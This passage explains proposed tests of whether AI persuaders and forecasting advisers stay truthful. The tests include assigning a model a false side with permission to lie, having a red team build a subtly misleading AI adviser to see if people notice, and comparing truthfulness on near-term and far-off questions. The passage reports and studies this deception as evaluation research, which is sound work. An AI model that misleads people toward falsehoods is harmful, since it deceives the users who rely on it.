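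The conversations with an assigned false side need several levels of pressure. Researchers could begin with a plain instruction, then add permission to lie, then write the opening of the argument themselves. Writing for Forethought, Finnveden suggested a tougher test for forecasts. A red team, a group that deliberately looks for failures, makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it can, and researchers see whether people notice. If a persuader chooses the truth when free but moves people a long way toward assigned falsehoods, the training has changed only its disposition. Developers might then offer it to the public with fixed instructions, but would have good reason not to let others write those instructions or to release the weights.

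Even this test covers only claims that can be checked within a year or so. Finnveden proposed using forecasts one to twelve months ahead to learn what also works for longer-range ones. He also suggested training a model only on text from before a certain date, perhaps 30 years ago, so that researchers could test its long-range forecasts immediately. Keeping later information out of the training text is difficult in practice, because web pages often change after their publication date.

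With either method, researchers could plot how strongly the persuader favours the truth against the time until each question resolves. If it favours the truth as strongly on questions that resolve in twelve months as on those that resolve in one week, that is some reason to trust it on questions three years out. If the tendency weakens steadily over that year, it will probably be weak for a claim about traffic ten years from now.
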